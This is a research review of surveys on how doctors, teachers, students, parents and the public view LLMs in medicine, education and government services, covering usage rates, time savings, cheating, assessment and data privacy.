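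In the Royal College of General Practitioners' survey, 62% of British GPs were concerned that over-reliance on technology would affect clinical skills, compared with 86% who were concerned about liability. When Blease and colleagues asked GPs about the next ten years, 16% expected AI to replace some core skills, 34% expected it to change which skills mattered most, and 41% expected core skills to stay largely the same. Among those who had a view on which skills or tasks AI could affect most, 89% chose documentation, 56% recalling medical knowledge and 48% solving diagnostic problems. Only 6% chose empathy, although LLMs have outscored doctors on it in several experiments.

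A question about "loss of skills" covers both typing up notes and spotting meningitis, so a doctor who is "very concerned" could be thinking of either. Losing the ability to spot meningitis would be much more serious. However, some doctors work out what they think about a patient while they write the note, so if they hand over the typing they might also lose some of the thinking.

Opinion surveys can't establish whether skills are declining, because a doctor who no longer thinks of a rare diagnosis won't notice the omission. To measure any decline, researchers would have to test doctors without AI, give a random half of them access to it for about a year, and then test them all again without it. A study of students would have to run longer, since what matters is how well they practise after they qualify.

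The American Medical Association only began asking doctors about skill loss from using AI in 2026, so its surveys can't yet show whether they become more or less worried as they get used to the technology. It also found that 92% wanted more training in AI and that 27% had received none.

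## What do teachers and lecturers think of LLMs in their work?

About six in ten American school teachers use AI in their work, mainly to prepare lessons and do paperwork, and most of them say it saves time. Few use it for marking. Teachers are much more pessimistic about students' use of AI. In spring 2026, only 9% thought AI was having a positive effect on school education overall, and more than half said it made it harder to assess what students know.

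### How many teachers use AI

The *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), by the polling company Ipsos, questioned a probability sample of 545 US teachers between 27 April and 5 May 2026 and found that 62% had used AI to help with their work. A year earlier, Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a study with the Walton Family Foundation, found that 60% of 2,232 public school teachers had used AI tools for work that school year. Those teachers came from a probability panel run by RAND, a research organisation.

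RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* found that 18% of teachers used AI tools in autumn 2023. This figure probably overstates the use of LLMs, because the tools teachers named included Google Classroom and adaptive learning systems as well as chatbots (Education Week, 2024). *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* (Barnard, Fesler and Loeb) reports that 53% of English, maths and science teachers used AI in their teaching tasks by 2025.

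Growth in teachers' use of AI seems to have stopped after a jump in 2025. The trade newspaper Education Week found that 34% of teachers used AI in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 (Langreo (2026), *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*). *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo (2026)) reported in November that use had held steady over the following year. Gallup's figure for the 2025–26 school year was 59% (Brenan (2026), *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Many of the remaining teachers may be hard to win over. When Education Week asked 651 teachers in early 2026 how eager they were to learn about using AI in their teaching, 13% said "not at all" and 24% said "slightly" (Education Week (2026)).

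Other surveys give very different figures for how many teachers use AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, reported 85% in *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*. In England, only 12% of teachers had never used AI for schoolwork, according to Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*, which uses data from Teacher Tapp, an app that puts three questions a day to more than 10,000 teachers. The largest survey, the OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), covered 280,000 educators in 55 education systems and found an average of 36% across OECD countries (*Results from TALIS 2024*).

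| Survey | Period | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| RAND | Autumn 2023 | 1,020 US public school teachers | AI tools for teaching | 18% |
| OECD | 2024 | Teachers in OECD countries | AI in their work | 36% |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | 2024–25 school year | US middle and high school teachers | Any use that year | 85% |
| Gallup | March–April 2025 | 2,232 US public school teachers | Use for work that school year | 60% |
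| Wespieser | November–December 2025 | About 8,000–10,000 teachers in England | Ever, for schoolwork | 88% |
| Ipsos | April–May 2026 | 545 US teachers | Ever, for work as a teacher | 62% |

CSBA's *AI’s risks and benefits according to teachers and students* explains that CDT surveyed only middle and high school teachers. Gallup found that these teachers use AI more than elementary teachers do, but the difference is only about ten points, so it can't explain CDT's 85%. CDT's figure probably includes teachers' personal use. Its equivalent figure for students, 86%, clearly includes personal use, since only 50% of students had used AI for school.

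The TALIS average is low partly because teachers answered in 2024. National figures vary widely, from 14% in France to 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence*). The survey's definition of AI included making predictions and suggesting decisions as well as generating text (School News' *New Zealand teachers use AI more than most OECD countries*), so some teachers counted as using AI may not have used an LLM.

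### Lesson preparation and paperwork

Teachers use AI most for work they do away from students. Among teachers in Ipsos's survey who used AI, 69% had used it to create study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials, 52% to plan lessons, 42% for administration and 41% to write to parents or write reports. Of all the teachers surveyed, 74% never used AI during lessons in a typical week, compared with 44% who never used it for preparation or administrative work.

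English teachers have similar habits, though these vary by type of school. Among those who use AI, primary teachers are more likely to use it to plan lessons (61%) and write school reports (55%), and secondary teachers to write quizzes (64%) and tests (54%).

Teachers who say they use AI to plan lessons may do so only occasionally. Wespieser reports that 54% of English teachers who had used AI for schoolwork used it to plan lessons, or nearly half of all teachers. But when Teacher Tapp asked teachers about their most recent lesson, only 14% had planned any of it with AI, and 1% had planned all of it with AI. Many said they used AI to get started or to adapt a text for pupils who read at different levels.

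Most teachers who use AI think it improves their teaching materials, but not by much. Ipsos found that 16% of users thought it had improved them a lot and 56% a little. Only 32% of all teachers agreed that AI was making them better teachers, and 52% disagreed. Even if everyone who agreed was an AI user, they would make up about half of users.

A trial in Turkey suggests that teachers may misjudge how LLMs affect their lessons. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes how researchers randomly gave some of 193 teachers at a private school chain an AI assistant built on ChatGPT, while the rest taught as usual. Over ten weeks in spring 2025, teachers with the assistant used it mostly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students rated classes as slightly less enjoyable, interesting and important than the other teachers' students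 did. Average exam results didn't change overall, but results fell among students whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial.

The researchers didn't observe lessons or study the AI-written materials, so they can't say why this happened. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that stronger teachers rewrote the AI's drafts and weaker ones used them unchanged. The other teachers could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of this particular assistant rather than the effect of using any AI.

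### How much time teachers say they save

Gallup reported that teachers who used AI at least weekly saved an average of 5.9 hours a week. To calculate this, Gallup asked about six tasks, such as making worksheets and marking. Teachers who used AI for a task at least monthly said whether it saved them time, lost them time or made no difference, and how many hours a week they saved or lost. Gallup then trimmed the most extreme answers, subtracted any time lost and added up the six tasks.

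Saving 5.9 hours a week adds up to about 221 hours over a school year of 37.4 weeks. Gallup calls this six weeks because teachers' contracts specify an average of 37.5 hours a week. But teachers actually work an average of 50 hours a week, according to the same report, which makes the saving about 4.4 weeks.

Ipsos asked users a single question about their total saving and got much lower answers:

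| Time saved per week | Share of users |
|---|---:|
| More than 5 hours | 8% |
| 3–5 hours | 14% |
| 1–2 hours | 34% |
| Less than 1 hour | 29% |
| None | 14% |

If we use the midpoint of each range and count "more than 5 hours" as six, the average is

0.08 × 6 + 0.14 × 4 + 0.34 × 1.5 + 0.29 × 0.5 ≈ 1.7 hours a week.

Gallup's 5.9 hours covers only weekly users, who made up 32% of teachers, while Ipsos's figures cover everyone who had ever used AI for work. Even if Gallup's less frequent users saved nothing, the average for all its users would be 5.9 × 32/60, or about 3.1 hours, nearly twice the Ipsos figure. The number of questions may explain much of the gap. Someone who rounds up six estimates will report a bigger total than someone who rounds up once, and a teacher who adapts an old quiz could count the same half hour under two tasks.

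Neither survey measured teachers' hours. Teachers had to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, which is hard. If a teacher makes a worksheet in 10 minutes with a chatbot and thinks it would have taken her 50 minutes to write herself, she reports saving 40 minutes. But without the chatbot she might have reused last year's worksheet, and she may forget to count the time spent correcting the chatbot's mistakes. To measure the saving, researchers would need records of how long comparable teachers worked with and without AI.

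Self-reports are still good evidence that teachers who use AI find it worthwhile. In Gallup's latest survey, 64% of these teachers said AI gave them more time for the parts of the job that mattered most to them, such as working with students, and only 7% said they lost time by using it (Utecht, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*).

### Marking and feedback

Teachers are more reluctant to use AI for marking than for preparing lessons. Only 15% of the AI users in Ipsos's survey of teachers, or about 9% of all teachers, had ever used it for grading or written feedback. Gallup found more use a year earlier, when 16% of all teachers used AI for this at least monthly and 37% used it that often to prepare lessons. Some teachers may have counted software that scores quizzes automatically.

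The share is apparently much higher in England, where Wespieser reports that 46% of teachers who had used AI for schoolwork used it for marking. This fits poorly with her conclusion that most use is for other tasks, although she adds that use for marking is "more limited in depth". The 46% could include teachers who only once asked a chatbot to comment on an essay.

These figures show what teachers do, which may differ from what they find acceptable. Of those who mark with AI, 57% told Gallup that it improved their grading and feedback. Others may avoid it because a wrong mark can harm a student, or because reading students' work shows them what the class has misunderstood. Teachers also get little help in deciding whether to use it. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 teachers in February and March 2026, in which 58%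 had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Of those who had some, 36% said it encouraged them to use AI, 10% said it discouraged them, and 54% said it did neither.

### Cheating and assessment

Teachers worry most that students will use AI to hand in work they haven't done, and learn little as a result. In Ipsos's survey, 55% said the statement that AI is "mostly just a shortcut" for avoiding work described their views extremely or very well, and 54% said the same of the statement that it makes critical thinking harder to learn. Only 9% felt as strongly that AI gives students more room to explore ideas, and 3% that it helps those who are behind to catch up.

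Teachers in other countries share this worry. About seven in ten teachers in TALIS were concerned that AI made plagiarism and cheating easier (OECD). In the 2023–24 school year, 52% of US teachers already said that generative AI had made them more distrustful of whether students' work was their own, and 64% said students at their school had got into trouble for using AI, or being accused of using it, on an assignment (Center for Democracy & Technology).

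If a chatbot can write a good essay, an essay written at home no longer shows what a student knows. In 2026, 57% of teachers told Ipsos that AI was making it harder to assess students' knowledge, while 27% disagreed. In response, 39% now require more work by hand, 39% require more work in class, and 16% set less homework. Only 13% have redesigned assignments so that students may use AI or are expected to.

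Handwritten or in-class assessment makes cheating harder, but it leaves less time for teaching and rules out long projects. Some tasks are difficult to protect from cheating at all. According to Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), one Californian teacher used to give extra credit to students who joined beach clean-ups and showed her a picture as proof. She has had to adapt because students can now fake assignments so easily.

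Teachers also have mixed feelings about software that claims to detect AI-written text. Most (64%) want their school or district to provide it free, but only 4% call it very reliable and 32% somewhat reliable. Another 42% have never used it. Among those who have used it, 48% don't rely on it at all to decide whether a student's work is their own, and 13% rely on it a lot. This caution is sensible because a false accusation can seriously harm a student.

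Damage to trust may matter as much as cheating. Ipsos found that 59% of teachers thought AI was eroding trust between students and teachers, which the pollster Mallory Newall called "one of the biggest red flags in the data". Even so, 78% thought the curriculum should include how to use AI responsibly.

### Do teachers who use AI worry less about students using it?

Gallup came closest to testing this. It asked teachers what would happen if their students used AI at least weekly, then compared the answers of teachers who used AI often, occasionally or not at all. The table shows the share who expected each outcome to increase:

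| Outcome for students | Teacher uses AI weekly | Uses it less often | Doesn't use it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Engagement in class | 48% | 28% | 25% |
| Problem solving | 31% | 15% | 12% |
| Critical thinking | 24% | 10% | 10% |
| Independent thinking | 20% | 9% | 9% |

Teachers who use AI weekly are about twice as likely as other teachers to expect it to benefit students. But occasional users are hardly more hopeful than teachers who don't use AI, so trying it doesn't seem to be enough to reassure people. Perhaps teachers see its value for students only after using it regularly, or perhaps those who were optimistic from the start became the regular users.

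The table shows only how many teachers expect improvements, so a teacher who doesn't expect critical thinking to increase might expect it to decline or to stay the same. Among all teachers, 52% expected weekly AI use to reduce students' critical thinking and 57% expected it to reduce independent thinking, but Gallup's report doesn't break these figures down by teachers' own use. Gallup also found that 56% of users favoured AI tools in schools, compared with 16% of non-users. That question didn't specify who would use the tools, so teachers could have been thinking of their own lesson planning.

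High school teachers are among the heaviest users of AI but also among the most likely to oppose it in schools. Gallup points out that their students use AI the most, including when they aren't supposed to. Teachers' views may therefore depend on how their students use AI as well as on their own experience with it.

Many teachers both use AI and worry about students using it. In Ipsos's survey, 62% had used AI for work and 55% strongly identified with the "shortcut" statement, so at least 17% fall into both groups. The two can be consistent, because a teacher who asks a chatbot for ten questions on photosynthesis already understands the subject and can spot a bad question, while a student who asks it for the answers may never learn the subject. Neither Ipsos nor Gallup has published figures on worry about cheating broken down by whether teachers use AI themselves, so there is no direct evidence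 yet of how the two are related.

### Errors, data, training and rules

Among teachers in England who don't use AI, 56% cite concerns about whether its information is reliable, 46% about cheating and plagiarism, and 46% about pupils relying on it too much. Another 35% think AI wouldn't save time because they would have to check its work, and 24% worry about data protection. Only 19% lack confidence in learning how to use it, so training in how to operate AI tools would do little for most of them.

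By autumn 2025, 50% of American teachers had had at least one training session on using AI in their work, up eight percentage points in a year (Langreo (2025), *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast*). Much of this training is brief. In an Education Week survey of teachers, principals and district leaders that autumn, 29% had had a single session and only 8% had ongoing training (Education Week (2026)).

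Estimates of how many schools have rules on AI vary because the questions differ. In Ipsos's survey, 33% of teachers said their school had a formal policy on students' use of AI, and 23% said it had one on teachers' use. Ash and Senseman found that 18% of teachers had received formal guidance on using AI tools themselves, 48% had received only informal guidance, such as a conversation, and 34% had received none. Even fewer teachers (6%) think the rules are clear, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026).

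There is only weak evidence that clearer rules encourage more teachers to use AI. Gallup found in 2025 that 70% of teachers at schools with an AI policy had used AI, compared with 60% at schools without one. Teachers at schools with a policy also saved more time, 2.3 hours a week per teacher compared with 1.7. Gallup calls this 26% more, but it is about 35% more. Schools where many teachers already use AI have more reason to write a policy, so the policies may not have caused the difference.

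### Lecturers

Lecturers' views may differ from school teachers' because their work is different. Many lecturers set their own exams, teach adults and use AI for research. Surveys that combine the two groups can't show whether their views differ. For example, Campus Technology's *Student and Teacher AI Use Jumps Nearly 30% in One Year* (2025) reports that 87% of teachers surveyed by Quizlet, a company that sells study tools, used AI. The sample of 500 included both high school and college teachers, so the figure for lecturers alone could be very different. Research was the most common use, which may reflect the college teachers in the sample.

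Teachers' use of AI varies by subject, which suggests that a lecturer's discipline could matter too. Gallup found that 71% of English teachers had used AI for work, compared with 66% of natural science teachers and 59% of maths teachers. Wespieser suggests that maths teachers in England use AI less for quizzes because they already have specialist software and because LLMs can miscalculate. The second reason is now much weaker, since current models do school maths well. In universities, how a course is examined may matter more than its subject. A history lecturer who relies on take-home essays has to rethink her assessment, while a colleague who examines students in person has little to change.

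## What do students, parents and the public think of LLMs in education?

Most students now use LLMs for schoolwork, and most also say that this harms critical thinking. They are much happier to have an LLM explain something than to hand in text it wrote. Most Americans support AI tutoring, but 68% don't want schools to share students' data with AI software.

### How many students use LLMs

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, each with a parent, from autumn 2025. It found that 54% of the teenagers had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, including 10% who did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help and 44% who did some or a little. The teenagers had used chatbots to research a topic (48%), solve maths problems (43%) and edit their own writing (35%).

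AI use is growing fast among younger students. RAND found that the share of American students from middle school to college who use AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December (eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026)). Middle and high school students accounted for most of the growth. In a more recent survey of US teenagers, 70% used AI for schoolwork (Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026)).

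The Higher Education Policy Institute's yearly study, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), found that 94% of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. RAND's *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) put use among American college students at 72% in the same month. The real difference is probably smaller than 22 points, because the British students were choosing from a list of tasks they had *ever* done, which included searching the internet with AI.

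### What counts as acceptable help

Stephenson and Armstrong asked students which uses of generative AI they had tried for assessed work, and which they would typically consider acceptable:

| Use of generative AI | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring thoughts | 39% | 43% |
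| Searching the internet | 36% | 39% |
| Writing text that the student then edits | 25% | 23% |
| Writing text, then editing it with a digital tool | 17% | 22% |
| Making visual aids, audio or other media | 13% | 18% |
| Writing text that goes in unedited | 12% | 15% |

Students' use of AI has nearly caught up with what they consider acceptable. In 2024, the share who found a given use acceptable was on average 16 percentage points higher than the share who had tried it. The average gap is now four points, mainly because use has grown. But the share of students handing in unedited AI text has also risen, from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in the latest survey.

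The format of the question is probably why only 58% of students accept having a concept explained, which is close to what a textbook does. Students ticked the uses they found acceptable, so an empty box could mean that a student objected, was unsure or had skimmed the list. RAND's respondents could say that a use was cheating, that it was not, or that it depended. Nearly 80% said that using AI to understand an assignment was not cheating, 72% said the same of brainstorming and 67% of looking up facts. Half said "it depends" about writing. Getting answers to homework was the use that most students would not excuse, but only 45% called it cheating outright.

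Students often have to work out for themselves when they can use AI. Only about a third told RAND that their school had a schoolwide rule on using AI for homework. According to K-12 Dive, 9% of middle school students and 7% of high school students said their school permitted it, although about half of them were using it. Most college students said the rules depended on the teacher.

### Fear of being accused

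In RAND's survey, 64% of American high school students worried that a teacher would accuse them of cheating with AI, according to *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026). Among college students, 86% believed that their teachers checked for AI use.

In Britain, the most common reason students gave for being less likely to use AI was the risk of being accused of cheating. 42% cited it, while 35% cited false results and 32% biased results. A year earlier, 53% cited the risk of an accusation, so students may be getting less nervous as universities change their rules.

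Neither survey separates fear of a false accusation from fear of a correct one, but comments collected by Stephenson and Armstrong show that some students do fear being falsely accused. One student described a "constant worry" about detection software despite never having used AI to write an assignment, and another avoided certain words in essays in case they looked like AI. Teachers put little faith in such software, but students may not know that.

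### Using AI while believing it harms thinking

In RAND's December survey, 67% of students said that using AI for schoolwork harmed critical thinking, up from 54% in February. The share was 78% among students who didn't use AI and 60% among those who did. Since 62% used it for homework, about 37% of all students (0.62 × 0.60) used AI for homework and said it harmed critical thinking.

Students who think AI is bad for learning may still use it if they expect their classmates to get better marks with it. Some British students complained that others who used AI scored higher "for not even doing their own work". *'Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked'* (Hale, 2026) reports that students feel pressured to use AI and that many would ban it if they could.

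When Stephenson and Armstrong asked students what made them more likely to use AI, 47% chose improving the quality of their work, 45% chose saving time and only 14% chose "because other students use AI". Competition with classmates could still explain some of the first two answers, since better work matters more when classmates' work is improving too. Students may also feel pressure from the job market, as 68% thought that using generative AI effectively was essential to thrive today. To measure the pressure from classmates, researchers could tell a random half of students how many others on their course use AI and see whether this changes their own use.

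Another explanation is that students expect AI to harm other people more than themselves. McClain and colleagues found that 26% of teenagers expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 15% expected one on themselves. In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed Dartmouth College students, high school seniors and American college students generally, who reported much more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves. According to Dartmouth's summary (2026), many suspected their classmates of taking shortcuts with AI, but hardly any admitted to it.

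Some of that gap could be due to dishonesty, because students have a reason to play down their own misuse even in a survey. The gap could also arise if a few students cheat openly and everyone notices. This could also help explain the answers to RAND's question, since a student can agree that AI "harms critical thinking" without meaning that it harms her own.

However, a sizeable minority of students do report harm to themselves. In Common Sense Media's survey, 39% of the teenagers who used AI felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments, and 38% said it led them to come up with fewer ideas of their own. *Will AI Weaken Students' Critical Thinking?* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) cites a global survey of more than 8,000 higher education students, in which about 20% of those using AI said they found it harder to solve problems independently without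 it. These shares are well below the 60% of users in RAND's survey who thought AI harmed critical thinking, as we would expect if some of RAND's respondents were thinking of other people.

Students who feel that AI has not harmed them may also be mistaken. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Those who had an AI tool but no feedback from lecturers scored lowest and were the most confident, while those who had both the tool and feedback did best.

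The third explanation is that students have different tasks in mind when they call AI harmful than when they use it. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found that 92% of students agreed that AI was harmful to writing, but the same students valued it for answering questions about concepts, making practice quizzes and study guides, and making progress on research projects. A student can consistently use a chatbot to test herself before an exam and think that people who have it write their essays learn nothing.

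This fits the most common uses well, but it can't account for everyone. In RAND's survey, students most often used AI to get better explanations of assignments (38%), and 66% of the teenage users in Common Sense Media's survey said it helped them understand schoolwork as well as finish it faster. But a third of RAND's respondents used AI to draft or revise writing, a skill that nearly all of Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's students thought it damaged. Among Common Sense Media's users, 63% got answers to schoolwork from AI, and 25% used the answers as they were.

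The simplest explanation may be that AI helps these students with homework that is often due the next morning, while they expect the harm to come later. People do many other things that they believe are bad for them. Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, says that AI is "too tempting and convenient" for students to resist.

The evidence therefore supports explanations based on different tasks and harm to others better than the one based on competition, though no survey has covered them all with the same students. In a good questionnaire, each student would report which tasks she uses AI for and how much she thinks each use harms her own learning and her classmates'.

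### Are students right to worry?

FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a study of ALEKS, an online maths platform, by Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, and researchers at McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which students can paste straight into a chatbot, with graphing problems, for which students using a chatbot have to upload a screenshot and then redraw the graph themselves.

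After ChatGPT came out, the time students spent on word problems fell. By the end of 2025 it was down 31% among high school students and 27% among college students, while time spent on graphing problems stayed about the same. On supervised college placement tests, the share of word problems students got right fell from about 80% to about 60%. Their results on graphing problems did not fall, so the pandemic or a general decline in maths is unlikely to be the cause.

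The researchers couldn't see whether students had a chatbot open. But students taking the placement test spent less time on word problems only when nobody was supervising them, which is hard to explain except by chatbot use. FutureEd also mentions a randomised experiment in Turkey in which high school students who used AI to study maths learned less than those who practised without it. However, AI tutors that hold back the answer until students have worked through the problem have improved results in controlled experiments.

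A person can judge AI task by task. Rismanchian, for example, used ChatGPT to polish the English in his papers until he noticed that he was losing the ability to write. He stopped using it for writing, but he still uses it to code.

### When the teacher uses AI

Students may feel differently about a teacher using an LLM to comment on or mark their work than about using one themselves. They can ignore feedback they request from a chatbot, but a mark goes on their record.

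Teenagers seem open to being taught by AI. McClain and colleagues asked them how today's AI would compare with people who do each of six tasks for a living. Teaching a skill was the only task that more teenagers expected AI to do better (34%) than worse (26%). They were most sceptical about hiring decisions, which 47% expected AI to do worse and 15% better. Marking resembles both tasks, since it involves explaining mistakes and judging a person. Teenagers might therefore welcome an LLM's comments on an essay but object to letting it decide the grade.

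More than 70% of parents polled in Massachusetts worried about biased AI evaluations of students' work, according to GBH's *Poll shows most Mass. K-12 students have used AI for schoolwork* (2026).

In medicine, people rate a message slightly lower when they believe AI wrote it. The effect could be larger in education if students feel that a teacher owes them a proper reading of their work, or smaller if they think an LLM is impartial. Researchers could measure it by randomly attributing the same comments on students' essays to the teacher, an LLM, or an LLM checked by the teacher. They could also record whether students revised their essays as well as how they rated the comments, because feedback that students like but don't use does little good.

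### Parents and children's data

McClain and colleagues found that 58% of American parents would be fine with their teenager using a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and 79% with using one to search for information. Only 18% would accept one for emotional support. Some parents don't know that their teenager uses chatbots, as 64% of the teenagers said they did but only 51% of parents thought so.

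Support for particular uses in schools has fallen. PDK International, an association of educators, polled 1,005 American adults by phone in June 2025 and compared their answers with those from 2024 (PDK International's *CTE Programs, Student Belonging, School Safety, and Addressing Teacher Shortages are Priorities* (2025)):

| Use of AI | Support in 2024 | Support in 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tutoring students | 65% | 60% |
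| Practice for standardised tests | 64% | 54% |
| Helping teachers plan lessons | 62% | 49% |
| Students preparing homework | 43% | 38% |

If the 2024 sample was about as large, the falls for lesson planning and test practice are too big to be due to chance, but the five-point falls for tutoring and homework could be. Lesson planning now has less support than tutoring, which is surprising because a teacher can check a lesson plan before using it. Perhaps people see tutoring as extra help and lesson planning as part of a teacher's paid job.

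The strongest objection concerns student data. In the same poll, 68% did not support sharing this data, which could include grades, test results and personal information, with AI software. Prothero (2025) gives nearly the same figure for the parents in the sample. More than 70% of the Massachusetts parents also worried about threats to student data privacy.

Parents have reason to be wary of school software in general. In December 2024, a breach at PowerSchool, whose systems thousands of American school districts use, exposed the records of 62 million students, some of which included Social Security numbers or special education status, according to The Century Foundation's *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools*. An AI tutor needs some information about a child to adapt to her, so parents who support AI tutoring but oppose sharing data may not be able to get the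 tutoring without the sharing. PDK's question grouped several kinds of data together, and parents might mind a tutor having last week's maths score much less than information about a disability.

Parents' overall view of AI in schools varies with who asks and how. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* reports that 75% of parents supported a pause and 25% opposed one. The shares add up to 100%, so unsure parents apparently had to pick a side or were left out of the figures. The institute published the poll a week after New York City's public schools announced a ban on AI up to eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year. The National School Choice Awareness Foundation, which promotes choice between schools, surveyed 2,053 parents in July 2026 and titled its report *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It’s Used Matters* (2026).

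Parents may want schools to pause and write rules for AI before they continue using it. This would fit a late 2025 survey of 2,290 American mothers, who were concerned about how much schools relied on educational technology but thought their children needed to learn to use AI for their future careers (Education Week).

### The general public

More Americans expect AI to harm education than to help it. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a probability sample of 1,320 adults what effect AI would have on "education and skill-development" over the next ten years. Forty percent expected a negative effect, 29% a positive one and 25% an equal mix. The question didn't mention LLMs, and skill development includes training at work as well as school.

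Even so, people were more pessimistic about most of the other subjects the centre asked about. For jobs, 58% expected a negative effect and 12% a positive one. For children's safety online, the figures were 61% and 11%.

Adults under 30, many of whom have studied alongside classmates using chatbots, were the most pessimistic about education, with 51% expecting a negative effect and 21% a positive one. The survey included only 213 of them, so the margin of error is about nine points after weighting, but the gap is too wide to be chance. People aged 65 and over were almost evenly divided, at 29% negative and 31% positive.

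## Do people accept AI in government services, and on what conditions?

Most people in the UK see a benefit in using AI to look for signs of cancer on scans, but fewer than half see one in using it to assess welfare claims. People who try the UK government's LLM chatbot mostly find it useful, though the latest survey of its users is very small. Many people say that laws, a right of appeal and better explanations would make them more comfortable with AI, but it is much less certain that these would lead them to accept more of it.

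### Cancer scans, chatbots and benefit claims

The best British evidence on how opinion varies between uses of AI comes from the second wave of a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In October and November 2024, 3,513 UK residents took part, 62% of those invited from a probability panel. Interviewers phoned 222 people who did not use the internet or preferred to talk. The researchers included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, then weighted the answers to match the population.

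The first wave had covered 17 uses of AI. The second covered only eight, so that everyone could answer about all of them. Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found each use, then chose specific benefits and concerns from a list. Leaving out software that predicts whether people will repay a loan, the results were:

| Use of AI | See it as beneficial | Most common concern |
|---|---:|---|
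| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | Police relying on it too much (57%) |
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 86% | Doctors relying on it too much (64%) |
| General-purpose LLMs | 63% | Weaker problem-solving or critical thinking (66%) |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | Less human contact (82%) |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare | 47% | Staff relying on it too much, and less allowance for individual circumstances (60% each) |
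| Driverless cars | 45% | Unreliability (69%) |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | Isolation from other people (68%) |

Many people saw both benefits and dangers in the same use of AI. 39% were concerned about facial recognition, and at least 30% must have found it both beneficial and concerning. Concern was higher for LLMs (47%), assessing welfare eligibility (59%) and mental health chatbots (63%).

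The researchers also subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating. The average was +1.34 for cancer scans, +0.38 for LLMs and −0.56 for mental health chatbots. Mental health chatbots may run on LLMs, so people seem to care more about what the software does than how it works. However, many may not have known that these chatbots could be LLMs.

The 59% figure shows how people react to AI that helps decide what happens to them. It is weak evidence of how they would feel about a government chatbot, because software that assesses eligibility for benefits is not an LLM.

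Only 18% of respondents had heard of AI that assesses welfare eligibility, so at least 41% of the public were concerned about a use they had just learned about from the questionnaire. Besides the two concerns in the table, 54% thought it would be hard to understand how the software reached a decision, and 52% thought it would be hard to tell who was responsible for a mistake.

Fewer people worried about discrimination. Only 14% thought the software would be more likely than welfare officers to discriminate, while 39% thought it less likely. This may be too optimistic. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) describes how a Dutch government system led to wrongful fraud accusations against 26,000 families, because its algorithm disproportionately targeted those with dual nationality or migrant backgrounds. In the British survey, 71% of Black respondents were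 concerned about AI in welfare, compared with 59% of the public.

Concern about this use rose 15 points from 44% in the first wave, two years earlier. This was the sharpest rise for any use covered in both waves, according to *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary by NatCen, which ran the second survey. The researchers call such comparisons indicative because the second sample had a different make-up and included Northern Ireland. But Northern Ireland has only about 3% of the UK's population, and the rise is too large to put down to chance.

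Concern rose for all six repeated uses, which suggests a general unease about AI. News about the welfare system was probably not the cause, since awareness of AI's use in welfare assessments hardly changed. Privacy was part of the concern, with the share of people worried about the security of their personal information in these assessments rising from 19% to 33%. The Post Office scandal, which was prominent in British news in 2024, may also have contributed. Faulty accounting software had led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of sub-postmasters. The software wasn't AI, but the story could make people nervous about officials who trust a computer over a person.

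### What people expect from governments that use AI

In 2025 the OECD asked people across its member countries how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes when using AI. Respondents answered from 0 to 10, and the OECD counted 6 or above as confident:

| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---:|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
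| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average, 35% of people were confident about none of the six, and 22% about five or six. More than 40% had low confidence in several countries, including the UK and Norway, while people in South Korea and Switzerland were notably more positive. Trust in government is high in Norway, so high trust did not always go with confidence in the government's use of AI.

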